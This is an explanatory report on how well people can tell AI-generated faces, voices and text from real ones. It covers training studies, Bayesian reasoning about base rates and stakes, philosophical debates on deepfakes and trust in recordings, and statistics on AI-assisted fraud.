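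Participants followed the AI faces' suggestions about as closely as those of real people, although a modest difference might not show up in a group this small. They relied more on faces they had judged to be real. They were more likely to copy those faces' numbers exactly, and when they didn't, their answers were about 8% closer to them. The researchers had not planned this second analysis. They had also told participants that real people had tried hard to be right, while the numbers shown with AI faces were random. Participants therefore had good reason to follow the faces they believed were real, and the result may be weak evidence of how people treat faces without such instructions.

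In another experiment, 116 people did the same task without hearing anything about AI faces. They were slightly more likely to copy the suggested number exactly when other people had rated the face as trustworthy. Among another 116 who knew from the start that some faces were artificial, this link disappeared. A trustworthy face can therefore make people rely slightly more on a suggestion, at least when they have no reason to question the picture. But the participants were only judging a count of letters for a small bonus.

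Economists usually test reliance with a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who may keep it all. None of these studies of AI faces and voices used one. The nearest evidence on money is *Age-related differences in trust decisions* (van Geen, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which compared younger and older adults. Participants learned how much money various people had shared and later decided whom to trust. Irrelevant facial features influenced the older adults more, partly because they were worse at remembering how much each person had shared. If the same is true of AI faces, an appealing profile picture will most influence people who know little about how its owner has behaved or have forgotten.

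## Whether people know how often they are wrong, and whether training helps

How harmful a low d′ is depends partly on whether people know when they are likely to be wrong. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who is unsure whether a profile picture is AI-generated may investigate the profile, while someone who feels certain may fall for it.

### Measuring insight

Comparing people's average confidence with their accuracy can show whether they know roughly how often they are right, but not whether they know which of their answers are wrong. Suppose three viewers each judge 100 faces, half of them AI-generated. Each gets 60 right and says she is sure of 50 of her answers.

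| | Viewer A | Viewer B | Viewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when sure | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Right when unsure | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Viewer A could use her confidence to decide which faces to check. Viewer B could learn nothing from hers, and viewer C would do better to check the faces she feels sure about.

Psychologists measure this kind of insight with meta-d′. It is the d′ that would produce a person's pattern of confidence ratings if her confidence and her answers came from the same impressions, so it has the same units as d′. Meta-d′ is positive for viewer A, about zero for viewer B and negative for viewer C. A general habit of reporting high or low confidence has little effect on it.

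Miller and colleagues calculated meta-d′ for their 124 viewers, who had rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each face. It was negative for 59% of them, meaning they tended to be surer when they were wrong. Most of this group, 51% of all viewers, also had a negative d′, so they did worse than guessing. Another 23% did badly but had some insight into their accuracy, 18% did well and had insight, and 8% did well without it.

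In the people behind the 51% figure, poor insight may largely follow from poor accuracy. Suppose a viewer takes good proportions as a sign of a human face, and this gives her a d′ of −0.5. When a face makes only a faint impression on her (0.2 standard deviations from her threshold), she is right about 47% of the time. When it makes a strong one (1.5 standard deviations), she feels much surer but is right only about 32% of the time. Her confidence correctly reflects the strength of the impression, but the impression tends to favor the wrong answer. Correcting that would improve both her accuracy and her insight.

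### Whether the worst viewers are the most confident

Miller and colleagues also found that participants who mistook more AI faces for human ones were more confident in their judgments of the AI faces, with a correlation of 0.39. The researchers had expected the opposite, because in other face tasks, such as eyewitness identification, errors are associated with lower confidence. They liken the result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people overestimate their competence at a task.

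On photographs, however, people who made more errors felt less confident (a correlation of −0.24). Response bias could produce both correlations if people who answered "human" more often also tended to feel more confident. They would make more errors on AI faces and fewer on photographs, even if they were no worse at the task overall. The correlation is stronger for AI faces, so response bias may not be the whole explanation.

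Two other studies did not find that the least accurate people were generally the most confident. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) asked 250 people a single question about how confident they were in distinguishing AI content. Their answers were almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.08). In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 1,667 adults judged portraits and later rated their own ability. Those who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.38). Age might explain some of this correlation, since younger adults were much more accurate and may also have been more confident.

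These results make sense if people need valid cues to judge their own accuracy. The adults in the portrait study were right 85% of the time, so most of them presumably used cues that worked and could tell when they had them. Miller and colleagues' participants relied on impressions that misled them. The comparison is rough, because a person's general opinion of her skill differs from her confidence in each answer.

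Opinion polls measure only people's general opinion of their own ability. For example, YouGov's *How confident are you that you can tell* (November 2026) asked Americans how confident they were that they could recognise advertisements made with AI. Polls like this can track whether confidence falls as generators improve, but they can't show that anyone is overconfident unless the same people also take a test.

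### People and AI models on the same portraits

The portrait study also tested 19 AI models on the same task. The 14 models tested in June 2026 did no better than adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also mistook 22.7% of the photographs for AI, so its overall accuracy was 88.6%. Its sensitivity (d′) was 3.4, compared with 2.3 for people in their twenties.

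The paper's full title also says that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", a word it uses for response bias. People of every age showed almost no bias toward either answer, while the two best models were biased in opposite directions. The best new models did well on confidence calibration, the sense used here. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, whereas some of the June models had overstated their accuracy by up to 29 points. The researchers did not ask people how sure they were about each portrait, so the results can't show whether people or models judge their own accuracy better.

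Nor are people always so even-handed. In the experiments on training described below, untrained viewers leaned clearly toward answering "real".

### Who does better than average

Accuracy in the portrait study fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. The participants were volunteers who found the test through social media and online communities, so the exact figures may not hold for the wider population.

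Skill at recognising faces helps a little. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognisers, people who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising human faces, and 89 motivated volunteers with above-average skills. Everyone judged whether each of 200 White faces was real or AI-generated, and half were AI-generated. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%.

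The super-recognisers also did 15% better than a more typical group. If that means 15 percentage points, the typical group scored about 42%, much like Miller and colleagues' participants. So the volunteers who were guessing may have done better than most people would.

The super-recognisers seem to have picked up on how average the AI faces looked, which the others missed. Dunn and colleagues used face-recognition software to measure how close each face was to the average, and the AI faces were closer than the photographs. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI the closer it was to the average. The volunteers showed no such pattern and relied more on age, often assuming that older-looking faces were real.

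Super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure, but the volunteers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy further, while combining the volunteers' answers did not help, as one would expect if most of them were guessing.

Even so, 57% is a small advantage, and the groups overlapped a good deal. Dunn told Dolan that some of the best scorers were not super-recognisers.

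Chow and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, suspected that telling AI faces from real ones depends on a broader skill than face recognition. Their participants saw an AI face and a photograph side by side for 1.5 seconds, then chose the real one, and did this 75 times. The first 100 people to return a week later got scores similar to their earlier ones (a correlation of 0.70), so the differences between people were fairly stable. Participants also took tests of recognising faces and of telling apart invented objects, such as Ziggerins and Greebles.

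The researchers conclude that general object recognition predicts success at detecting AI faces better than face recognition does. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* makes the stronger claim that face recognition did not predict success at all. But the raw correlations with success were nearly identical, at 0.22 for object recognition and 0.20 for face recognition. Object recognition was the better predictor once a statistical model accounted for measurement error and the large overlap between the two skills. This is consistent with the super-recognisers' small advantage, since people who are very good at recognising faces tend to be good at recognising objects too.

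Experience with AI made no difference to scores on the Vanderbilt test, unlike in the study of text, where the expert readers were frequent chatbot users. This may be because using an image generator gives people practice with that generator's pictures, while the test used faces from an early GAN. Chow and colleagues chose that generator because newer faces might have left everybody guessing and hidden any differences in skill. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, has since studied object recognition using faces from ChatGPT-4o alongside poor-quality webcam photographs.

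### Teaching people to find rendering errors

When the super-recogniser results came out in February 2026, Gilbert (2026) wrote in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that the group's limited success suggested that people could not easily learn to spot AI faces. Earlier attempts at training somewhat supported this view. Pooled accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection was only 62.2%, and most training had taught people to look for flaws that generators were ceasing to produce.

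*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on StyleGAN3 faces with 664 people, 283 of them super-recognisers. The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI faces with captions pointing out a flaw, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again. The researchers compared trained participants with a separate untrained group, so they did not measure anyone's improvement.

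The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that ordinary viewers without training recognised 31% of the AI faces, while those with training recognised 51%. Super-recognisers recognised 41% without training and 64% with it. These results make five minutes of training look very effective.

Training stopped ordinary viewers from seeing AI faces as more real than photographs, but they still couldn't tell the two apart. Their d′ was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Training also removed a lean toward answering "real" (c was 0.34 without training and almost exactly zero with it). By a rough calculation from these averages, this change in bias accounts for more than half of the extra AI faces caught, and the share of photographs wrongly called AI rose from about 46% to about 51%.

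A second test avoided response bias by showing an AI face beside a photograph of a real one. Ordinary viewers identified the AI face in 42% of pairs without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers did so in 54% without training and 64% with it. Some of the gain may have come from looking longer, since trained ordinary viewers spent about 3 seconds on a single face, compared with 1.6 seconds for untrained ones.

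Super-recognisers gained about as much from the lesson as everyone else. Gray and colleagues think super-recognisers had been relying on cues other than rendering errors, because they should have had less to learn if they were already finding those errors. That fits Dunn and colleagues' finding about average-looking faces.

*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a similar trade-off among 184 people randomly assigned to training or no training. After a short session, the trained group had become better at recognising AI faces but worse at recognising real ones, so it was only 2.79 percentage points more accurate overall than the untrained group.

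### Teaching people to reinterpret their impressions

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) starts from Miller and colleagues' finding that people notice useful differences between AI faces and photographs but misread them. Viewers may therefore only need to learn whether the impressions they already have indicate an AI face or a photograph.

Dawel, Mah and colleagues describe the procedure in *People can learn to spot AI faces*. Forty-five people took a test in a laboratory at the Australian National University, then rated about 100 faces on six qualities. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated but left them to work out how the six qualities differed. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Participants then took another test with faces that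 had not appeared in the training.

In one task, participants had to pick out an AI face shown with two photographs. Their average score rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved, and several people came close to 100%. They also answered faster.

Random guessing among three faces would give a score of 33%, so participants started only slightly above chance. Under the standard assumptions, their scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 before training and 1.7 after it. If the same people judged faces one at a time, they would score about 55% before training and 80% after it, which is a large gain but not a doubling.

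| Training | Viewers | d′ without training | d′ with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering errors (Gray and colleagues) | Ordinary | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Rendering errors (Gray and colleagues) | Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Six impressions (Dawel and colleagues) | Ordinary | about 0.2 | about 1.7 |

Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after the training, as Dawel and colleagues also report. This is the strongest sign that people need valid cues to judge how often they are wrong, because the same participants gained the cues and this ability together.

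The result is unlikely to be a fluke or an effect of practice. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out repetition as the explanation for the gains. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training with new participants and got equally strong results, and an online version worked as well as the laboratory one. MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* quotes Jim Tanaka, who led the Canadian team, as saying that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. That is well short of doubling, but he may have been referring to a different test or way of counting.

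It is less clear why this training worked so much better than the lesson on rendering errors. Dawel and colleagues credit the six impressions, but their participants also spent up to an hour with about 100 labelled faces, while Gray and colleagues' participants spent five minutes and got feedback on ten. Taking the test twice controls for practice at the test, but not for seeing the labelled faces. A fairer comparison would give one group an hour of labelled faces without the ratings, and another an hour of practice at finding rendering errors.

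### Whether training is worth it

The case for training has become much stronger since early 2026. People who had scored barely above chance learned to recognise convincing AI faces in about an hour, and an online course would cost little to run. Dawel and colleagues also argue that broad impressions may be harder for developers to remove than specific flaws such as a badly drawn ear. They think AI faces look average because of a bias inherent in how generators learn.

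However, Dawel and colleagues trained and tested people only on StyleGAN3 faces. StyleGAN faces look less distinctive than photographs of real people. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, and people rated those as more distinctive than the real ones. Someone who had learned to suspect undistinctive faces would therefore tend to suspect the real people in that experiment, unless the other five impressions led them to the right answer.

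Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may change from one model to another. They think updating the training images could solve this, but they have not yet shown that it does. A fraudster could also weaken the cues by generating fifty StyleGAN faces and choosing one with a crooked smile.

Nobody yet knows how long the benefit lasts, or whether the training works for children and older adults. The question about older adults matters most because people in their sixties did so poorly in the portrait study. Dawel and colleagues recommend looking at many examples on websites such as Which Face Is Real, but this practice may not keep the skill current. That site's AI faces come from StyleGAN, and Chow and colleagues took their early GAN faces from it.

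Outdated training could leave people worse off than no training. Suppose a viewer learns to judge correctly whether a face is real or AI-generated 80% of the time and, with feedback, comes to feel about 80% sure of her answers. A new generator then produces faces without the qualities she learned to notice, and her accuracy falls to 50%. Outside the laboratory she gets no feedback, so she may still feel 80% sure, which is now 30 points too high. She may then trust a fake profile that she would have checked before the training.

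Miller and colleagues warned of this danger in 2023. They suggested it might help more to teach people how realistic AI faces have become and how often viewers misjudge them, and they cited an experiment in which people who learned how unreliable memory is became more resistant to misinformation. Such a lesson offers no new cue, so it can't be expected to raise d′. But it could make people less confident in judgments that are often wrong, and it would not go out of date when a new generator appeared.

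For now, training on faces makes most sense for people who check identities at work, because an employer can keep supplying labelled examples from current generators and retest staff on them. Gray and colleagues propose using trained super-recognisers in this way, though those in their study still missed 36% of the AI faces.

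## What it is reasonable to believe when looking closely tells you nothing

Software could, by an almost impossible coincidence, generate an image file that matches in every pixel one a camera recorded in a street in Lisbon. Someone who receives one of the two files without being told where it came from can't work out which it is. Sharper eyes, more training or better software would not help, because the files differ only in their history.

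A fake can cause the same difficulty without duplicating a real photograph. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, predict cheap fakes that can't be distinguished from genuine recordings by examining the content alone. People can already barely tell many fake still images from real ones. Software may be losing this ability too. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, said that deepfakes now evade tools he created to spot them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

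### How a tell changes a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. When a picture looks AI-generated to a viewer, the rule takes this form:

odds after looking = odds before looking × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before a viewer looks at a picture, the odds that it is AI-generated come from the base rate, which is the share of AI pictures in that setting. If the picture looks real to her, those odds are multiplied by the share of AI pictures she mistakes for real, divided by the share of real pictures she accepts as real.

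Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-generated, a base rate of 10%. Ana flags 71% of the AI pictures and 25% of the real ones. Ben flags 54% of the AI pictures and 46% of the real ones. Ana's hit rate matches Das's figure for early Midjourney, and Ben's matches the figure for recent models, but the false-alarm rates are invented.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures that look AI | 71 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
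| Real pictures that look AI | 225 of 900 | 414 of 900 |
| Chance of AI if it looks AI | 71 of 296 (24%) | 54 of 468 (11.5%) |
| Chance of AI if it looks real | 29 of 704 (4%) | 46 of 532 (8.6%) |

Ana's impression is useful, but even a picture that looks artificial to her is probably real, because real pictures are nine times as common as AI-generated ones. Ben's estimate of the probability that a picture is AI-generated should stay close to 10% whatever he sees. If his hit rate and false-alarm rate were equal, the multiplier would be 1 and his estimate should stay at exactly 10%. The same is true of the two identical files, since anything that prompts the answer "AI" for one would prompt it for the other.

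When you can't tell by looking closely whether something is AI-generated, the chance that it is stays what it was before you looked, rather than becoming fifty-fifty. That chance might be 1% for a friend's holiday photo and 90% for a celebrity's investment advice.

A reversed tell is worse than none for someone who doesn't know it has reversed, because it makes them less suspicious when they should be more so. If 10% of the profiles on a site were AI-generated ones like those that Jakesch and colleagues selected to pass as human, and readers judged them as in that experiment, a profile that seemed human would have a 12.4% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 7.3% for one that didn't.

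### How the stakes set the limit

Whether to rely on an item depends on what you could gain or lose, as well as on how likely it is to be fake. Let p be the chance that the item is fake, B the gain from relying on it if it is real, and L the loss from relying on it if it is fake. Compared with ignoring the item, relying on it brings an average gain of (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L).

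Suppose an accounts clerk receives a voice message from a supplier with new bank details for a $10,000 payment. If the message is genuine, paying at once avoids a $100 late fee. If it is fake, the $10,000 is lost. Acting on the message is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it is fake is below 100/10,100, or about 1%. If one in ten such messages were fake, the clerk shouldn't act on it even with an ear as good as Ana's eye, because a message that sounded real would still have a 4% chance of being fake.

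Looking or listening closely is useful only when it could change the decision. At a 10% base rate, Ana's impression matters only if the limit falls between 4% and 24%, and Ben's only if it falls between 8.6% and 11.5%, a range too narrow to include many real decisions. Someone admiring a picture of a waterfall loses almost nothing if software made it, so she can enjoy it without examining it.

The rule also explains how a person can doubt a voice and still reasonably pay. Even if Deborah Del Mastro had valued saving her daughter at only $500,000, refusing to risk $5,400 would have made sense only if more than about 99% of such calls were frauds. That may well be true, but few people could be sure of it while listening to what sounds like their child crying.

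However, the rule compares only relying and not relying. When the stakes are high, a quick check is better than either. Ringing her daughter would have been such a check for Del Mastro, but the caller made that hard by keeping her on the line for hours.

### Whether trust in recordings must collapse

Some writers fear that once people can't recognise fakes, they will have no good reason to believe any recording. The argument for this comes down to four claims:

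1. People can't tell fake recordings from genuine ones by looking or listening.
2. They have no other way to tell them apart.
3. A recording that a person can't tell from a fake gives her no reason to believe what it shows.
4. People's word is reliable partly because recordings can expose a lie.

If the first three are true, recordings have lost their value as evidence. If the fourth is also true, what people say becomes less trustworthy too.

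The claim that looking and listening closely tell you nothing isn't yet true of all AI-generated content, but it will probably become more accurate, so it makes sense to assume it and see whether the rest of the argument follows.

In many ordinary situations, people who can't tell from a recording itself whether it is real have another way to judge it, because they often know who supplied it. Diamantis and colleagues discuss the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, who argues that a video's value as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. On his view, people can doubt footage from unknown accounts and still rely on broadcasters they trust. Diamantis and colleagues reply that this doesn't help the broadcaster, which has to judge footage from strangers, or a court, where neither side has much reason to trust the other. Their objection is fair, but it shows only that some people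 will find recordings much harder to judge than others will.

#### How much information a recording carries

The third claim, that a recording gives no reason for belief if it could pass for a fake, is wrong even when the source adds no reason to believe it. Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He defines a signal as carrying information about a claim when it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false (quoted in Diamantis et al.), which makes information a matter of degree.

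Suppose there is a 1% chance that a mayor took a bribe. If she took it, there is a 20% chance that footage will surface. If she didn't, somebody might fake the footage. The table shows how likely she is to be guilty once a video appears, for three hypothetical rates of faking.

| Chance of a fake appearing if she is innocent | Chance that she is guilty, given the video |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% |
| 2% | 9% |
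| 20% | 1% |

In all three rows, the viewer can't tell a fake from a genuine video. The video is still strong evidence when such fakes are rare, and it becomes worthless only when an innocent mayor is as likely as a guilty one to appear in a video like this. Recordings can therefore still be useful when viewers can't detect fakes, but they can become nearly useless when fakes are easy to make and somebody has a motive to produce one.

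Philosophers disagree about how large the loss is. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argue that the threat might still be negligible. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argues that deepfakes are not especially suited to producing believable political falsehoods. Both papers were written before fakes became as convincing and as cheap to make as they are now. The size of the loss seems to depend on what a video shows, because few people would bother to fake a neighbour's parked car, while many might fake a politician taking a bribe.

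#### Whether a viewer can still know

A stricter version of the third claim concerns knowledge. In a well-known thought experiment, a man drives through a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have been wrong. Someone who happens to watch a genuine video among many fakes may be in the same position. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, makes the related point that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when people's beliefs are true.

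Even if convincing fakes are still rare, that isn't enough to show that we can know things from videos under Duncan Pritchard's influential theory of knowledge, as Matthews (2023) explains in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. Pritchard considers how easily a belief could have been false, rather than how probable the error was. He makes this distinction to handle lotteries. A person with one ticket in a million will almost certainly lose, but it seems wrong to say that she knows before the draw that she will lose.

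Diamantis and colleagues argue that doubt about recordings is harder to answer than René Descartes' doubt about the whole external world. Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about everything. People have evidence that deepfakes exist, but none that such a demon does. The demon's illusions were also consistent, while two convincing videos can contradict each other.

Even if these arguments show that people know less from video than they used to, whether people should still rely on it depends on how likely a fake is and how much harm a mistake would do. Some counterfeit banknotes are hard to recognise too, but a shopkeeper who refused all cash would usually lose more than she saved.

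#### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings keep people honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more. People who know that somebody may have filmed an event have a reason to describe it accurately. If they can dismiss any recording as a fake, they have less reason to be accurate, even if no fake ever fools anyone.

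Photoshop is an obvious problem for this argument, since people have known for decades that photographs can mislead and still mostly trust one another. Rini replies that people who doubted a photograph could fall back on video, but video has no similar fallback. For example, when a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden with his wife's finger in his mouth at a rally, a journalist looked for video to find out whether somebody had doctored it.

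Rini also points out that software lets people answer a challenge quickly with fake video. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two recordings from different angles, which were convincing partly because nobody could have faked two matching videos so quickly.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes Rini's starting assumption that people could ever take a recording at face value. He compares recordings with instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, whether or not she thinks about them. Similarly, someone who trusts a news photograph relies on a practice in which photographers who fake pictures lose their standing.

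A good deal of historical evidence supports this view. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert photographed actors, pasted other people's heads onto their bodies and sold the results as scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. An editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "Everybody 'fakes'". According to Habgood-Coote, news photographs later became more trustworthy because journalists began to use "fake" as an insult rather than a neutral term and to treat manipulation as misconduct. The pictures had not become harder to alter. If this is right, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, a partial loss like the one Fallis describes.

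Habgood-Coote's argument works better for a news agency's photographs than for a clip from a stranger. Diamantis and colleagues object that a rule against faking is hard to enforce when nobody can detect the fakes, and an anonymous account has no professional standing to lose. Part of his case is also out of date. In 2023 he could say that making a realistic deepfake took skill, many images of the target and a powerful computer, but a written description is now enough to produce a clip that most viewers take for real.

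Rini's argument has a different weakness. She suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became common, but she offers no measurement, so it is hard to say how much honesty depends on the fear of being filmed. She accepts that people managed without recordings before the nineteenth century, but she worries that nobody alive has practice at it and that people might become too gullible or too suspicious while they learn. Surveys and experiments can test whether people have grown more suspicious.

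Recordings can inform even people who can't recognise fakes, so on balance it doesn't follow that trust in recordings should collapse. But recordings do lose some of their value as evidence, most of all where the source is unknown and somebody has a motive to deceive.

### Signs that impostors can't afford

Recordings were good evidence partly because they were hard to fake. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach gave a general account of such signs in *Trust in Signs* (2001). A person deciding whether to trust someone can't see qualities such as honesty, so she looks for visible signs of them. Impostors imitate these signs, so a sign is useful only if trustworthy people can show it easily and impostors can't. It is strong evidence if faking it would be more trouble than it was worth to an impostor, but it is no evidence if he can fake it effortlessly, however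 natural it looks.

A familiar voice used to be an excellent sign by this standard, because a daughter speaks in her own voice without effort and very few strangers could have copied it. Voice cloning has made copying it easy. AI has also made it easy to fake a pair of matching videos or a fluent, well-spelled letter.

A sign that is hard to fake only because of the current state of technology can't be relied on for long. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) suggested 3D video as a possible replacement for ordinary recordings, because it was still difficult and expensive to make. That would work only until somebody automated the process. Other signs are hard to fake for reasons that better generators don't remove. An impostor who wants an account with a ten-year history has to wait ten years or get somebody else's password. A good reputation is useful in a different way, because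 its owner can lose it by lying and so has a reason to be honest.

Nobody has time to weigh signs like these for every message. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory (2014) that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. He considers this sensible because most messages are honest and people are poor at recognising lies from a speaker's manner. They usually discover a lie later, from other evidence.

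Levine wrote about lies rather than synthetic media, but the two situations are much alike, because people have always had to rely on words without being able to see whether the speaker meant them. Under the stakes rule, it is reasonable to believe a message by default whenever the share of deceptive messages is below the limit for the decision. Grounds for suspicion matter because they show that a message belongs to a group in which deception is more common.

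Some of those grounds have disappeared along with the tells, but an unknown phone number, a demand for money and pressure to stay on the line are as suspicious as ever, and the call to Del Mastro had all three.

### Which base rate to use

When people can't learn anything by looking closely, they should rely largely on the base rate, so choosing the wrong one is a serious mistake. The best recent figures are for text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used software to look for signs of AI writing in 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive. About 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample had such signs. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) gives the exact figure as 9.6%, and reports 35% for pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

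In early 2026 the software flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

These numbers include the software's mistakes. Before ChatGPT existed, the software flagged about 1% of pages, nearly all of them presumably written by people. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches every AI page, a measured share of 9.6% means a true share of about 8.7%. If it catches only 80% of AI pages, the true share is about 10.9%. The correction is small for the web as a whole, but wrongly flagged pages could account for much of the figure for government and university sites.

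A more important limitation is that the sample gives every page equal weight, however many people read it. Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, also notes that the sample probably underrepresents sites behind a paywall or login, which would affect much of social media. The 10% is therefore a poor guide to what a person sees in a day.

Farid's estimate comes closer to that. He estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. This is one expert's estimate, and it doesn't conflict with Pew's figure because "fake" covers different material from "written or substantially edited by AI".

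The next table applies Ana's and Ben's error rates to four base rates to show how much the choice matters. The results are only illustrations, because Pew's figures are for text and Ana's and Ben's are for images.

| Base rate | Ana: looks AI | Ana: looks real | Ben: looks AI | Ben: looks real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 24% | 4% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| 35% | 60% | 17% | 39% | 31% |
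| 50% | 74% | 28% | 54% | 46% |

Which row Ben is in matters far more than anything he notices in the picture, so he would do better to spend his time working that out.

In general, someone judging a file should use the narrowest group of similar items for which he has a reasonable idea of how common fakes are. "Pictures from accounts less than a month old that ask for donations" is a much better group than "everything on the internet", provided someone has counted the fakes in it. The group should reflect who gains from a fake, because fakes are not spread evenly. Diamantis and colleagues expect them to be more common in courtrooms than elsewhere, since people in a lawsuit have strong reasons to invent evidence. A record of the file's origin can matter too, but how much a missing record means depends on how many genuine files have one.

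Often nobody has counted how many messages of a given kind are fake, so the person has to guess. The stakes rule shows how accurate the guess needs to be. The clerk with the $10,000 payment doesn't need to know whether 5% or 50% of such messages are fake, because both are far above the 1% limit.

### AI-made and false are different things

AI-written text can be accurate, so the share of text written by AI is not the share that is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI writes 35% of new pages and that 10% of those contain a serious error, compared with 8% of pages by people. A new page then has an 8.7% chance of containing a serious error, and learning that AI wrote it raises this only to 10%. A reader who wants to know whether the page is right would gain little by finding out who wrote it. Finding out would be more useful if the error rate for AI pages were 30%, because learning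 that AI wrote the page would then raise the chance from about 16% to 30%. The value of spotting AI writing therefore depends on how much more often it is wrong than human writing, which differs by subject and by model.

Origin matters more for a recording, but proving that a recording is fake still doesn't show that the event never happened. CBS News describes a dispute over a missile that hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Proving the video was fake would have removed that evidence, but it would not have shown that the missile came from anyone else. Likewise, if an examiner proved that the footage of the mayor was fake, the chance that she took the bribe would go back to about 1%, where it was before the video appeared, not to zero.

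## What happens to trust in practice

As the signs of AI disappear, people could go on believing convincing fakes, or they could start to doubt everything, including real material. They could also keep telling true from false about as well as before by relying on other evidence, such as who sent a message.

Belief in fakes, general scepticism and the ability to tell true from false need different measures. Fraud losses and the share of people in an experiment who accept a false claim both suggest that people believe fakes. General scepticism means believing both real and fake material less, so researchers can detect it only if they also ask about genuine material. In signal detection terms, people become more willing to answer "fake" while their ability to distinguish real from fake (d′) stays the same. To test whether people can still tell true from false, researchers would have to let them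 use all the evidence they normally have.

The outcomes can also occur together. Someone might wire money to a cloned voice and, a week later, dismiss a genuine news clip.

### Money lost to fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI for the first time in its report on 2025. AI featured in 22,364 complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land gives totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for all online crime. Complaints involving AI made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with about $20,000 for other complaints.

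This doesn't mean that AI doubles the loss from a scam. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and they tend to cause large losses with or without AI. That leaves about $261 million for all other AI-assisted fraud, including calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, mentions such calls but gives no separate figure for them. It reports that older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

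The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. PPC Land describes them as covering complaints "referencing AI", and a victim who never suspected AI would have no reason to mention it. Businesses lost $3 billion in 2025 to criminals who hijacked or imitated work email, according to IC3, and the victims would seldom know whether a chatbot had written the messages. People may also blame AI when it wasn't used. A frightened parent might mistake a sobbing stranger for her child and later blame voice cloning.

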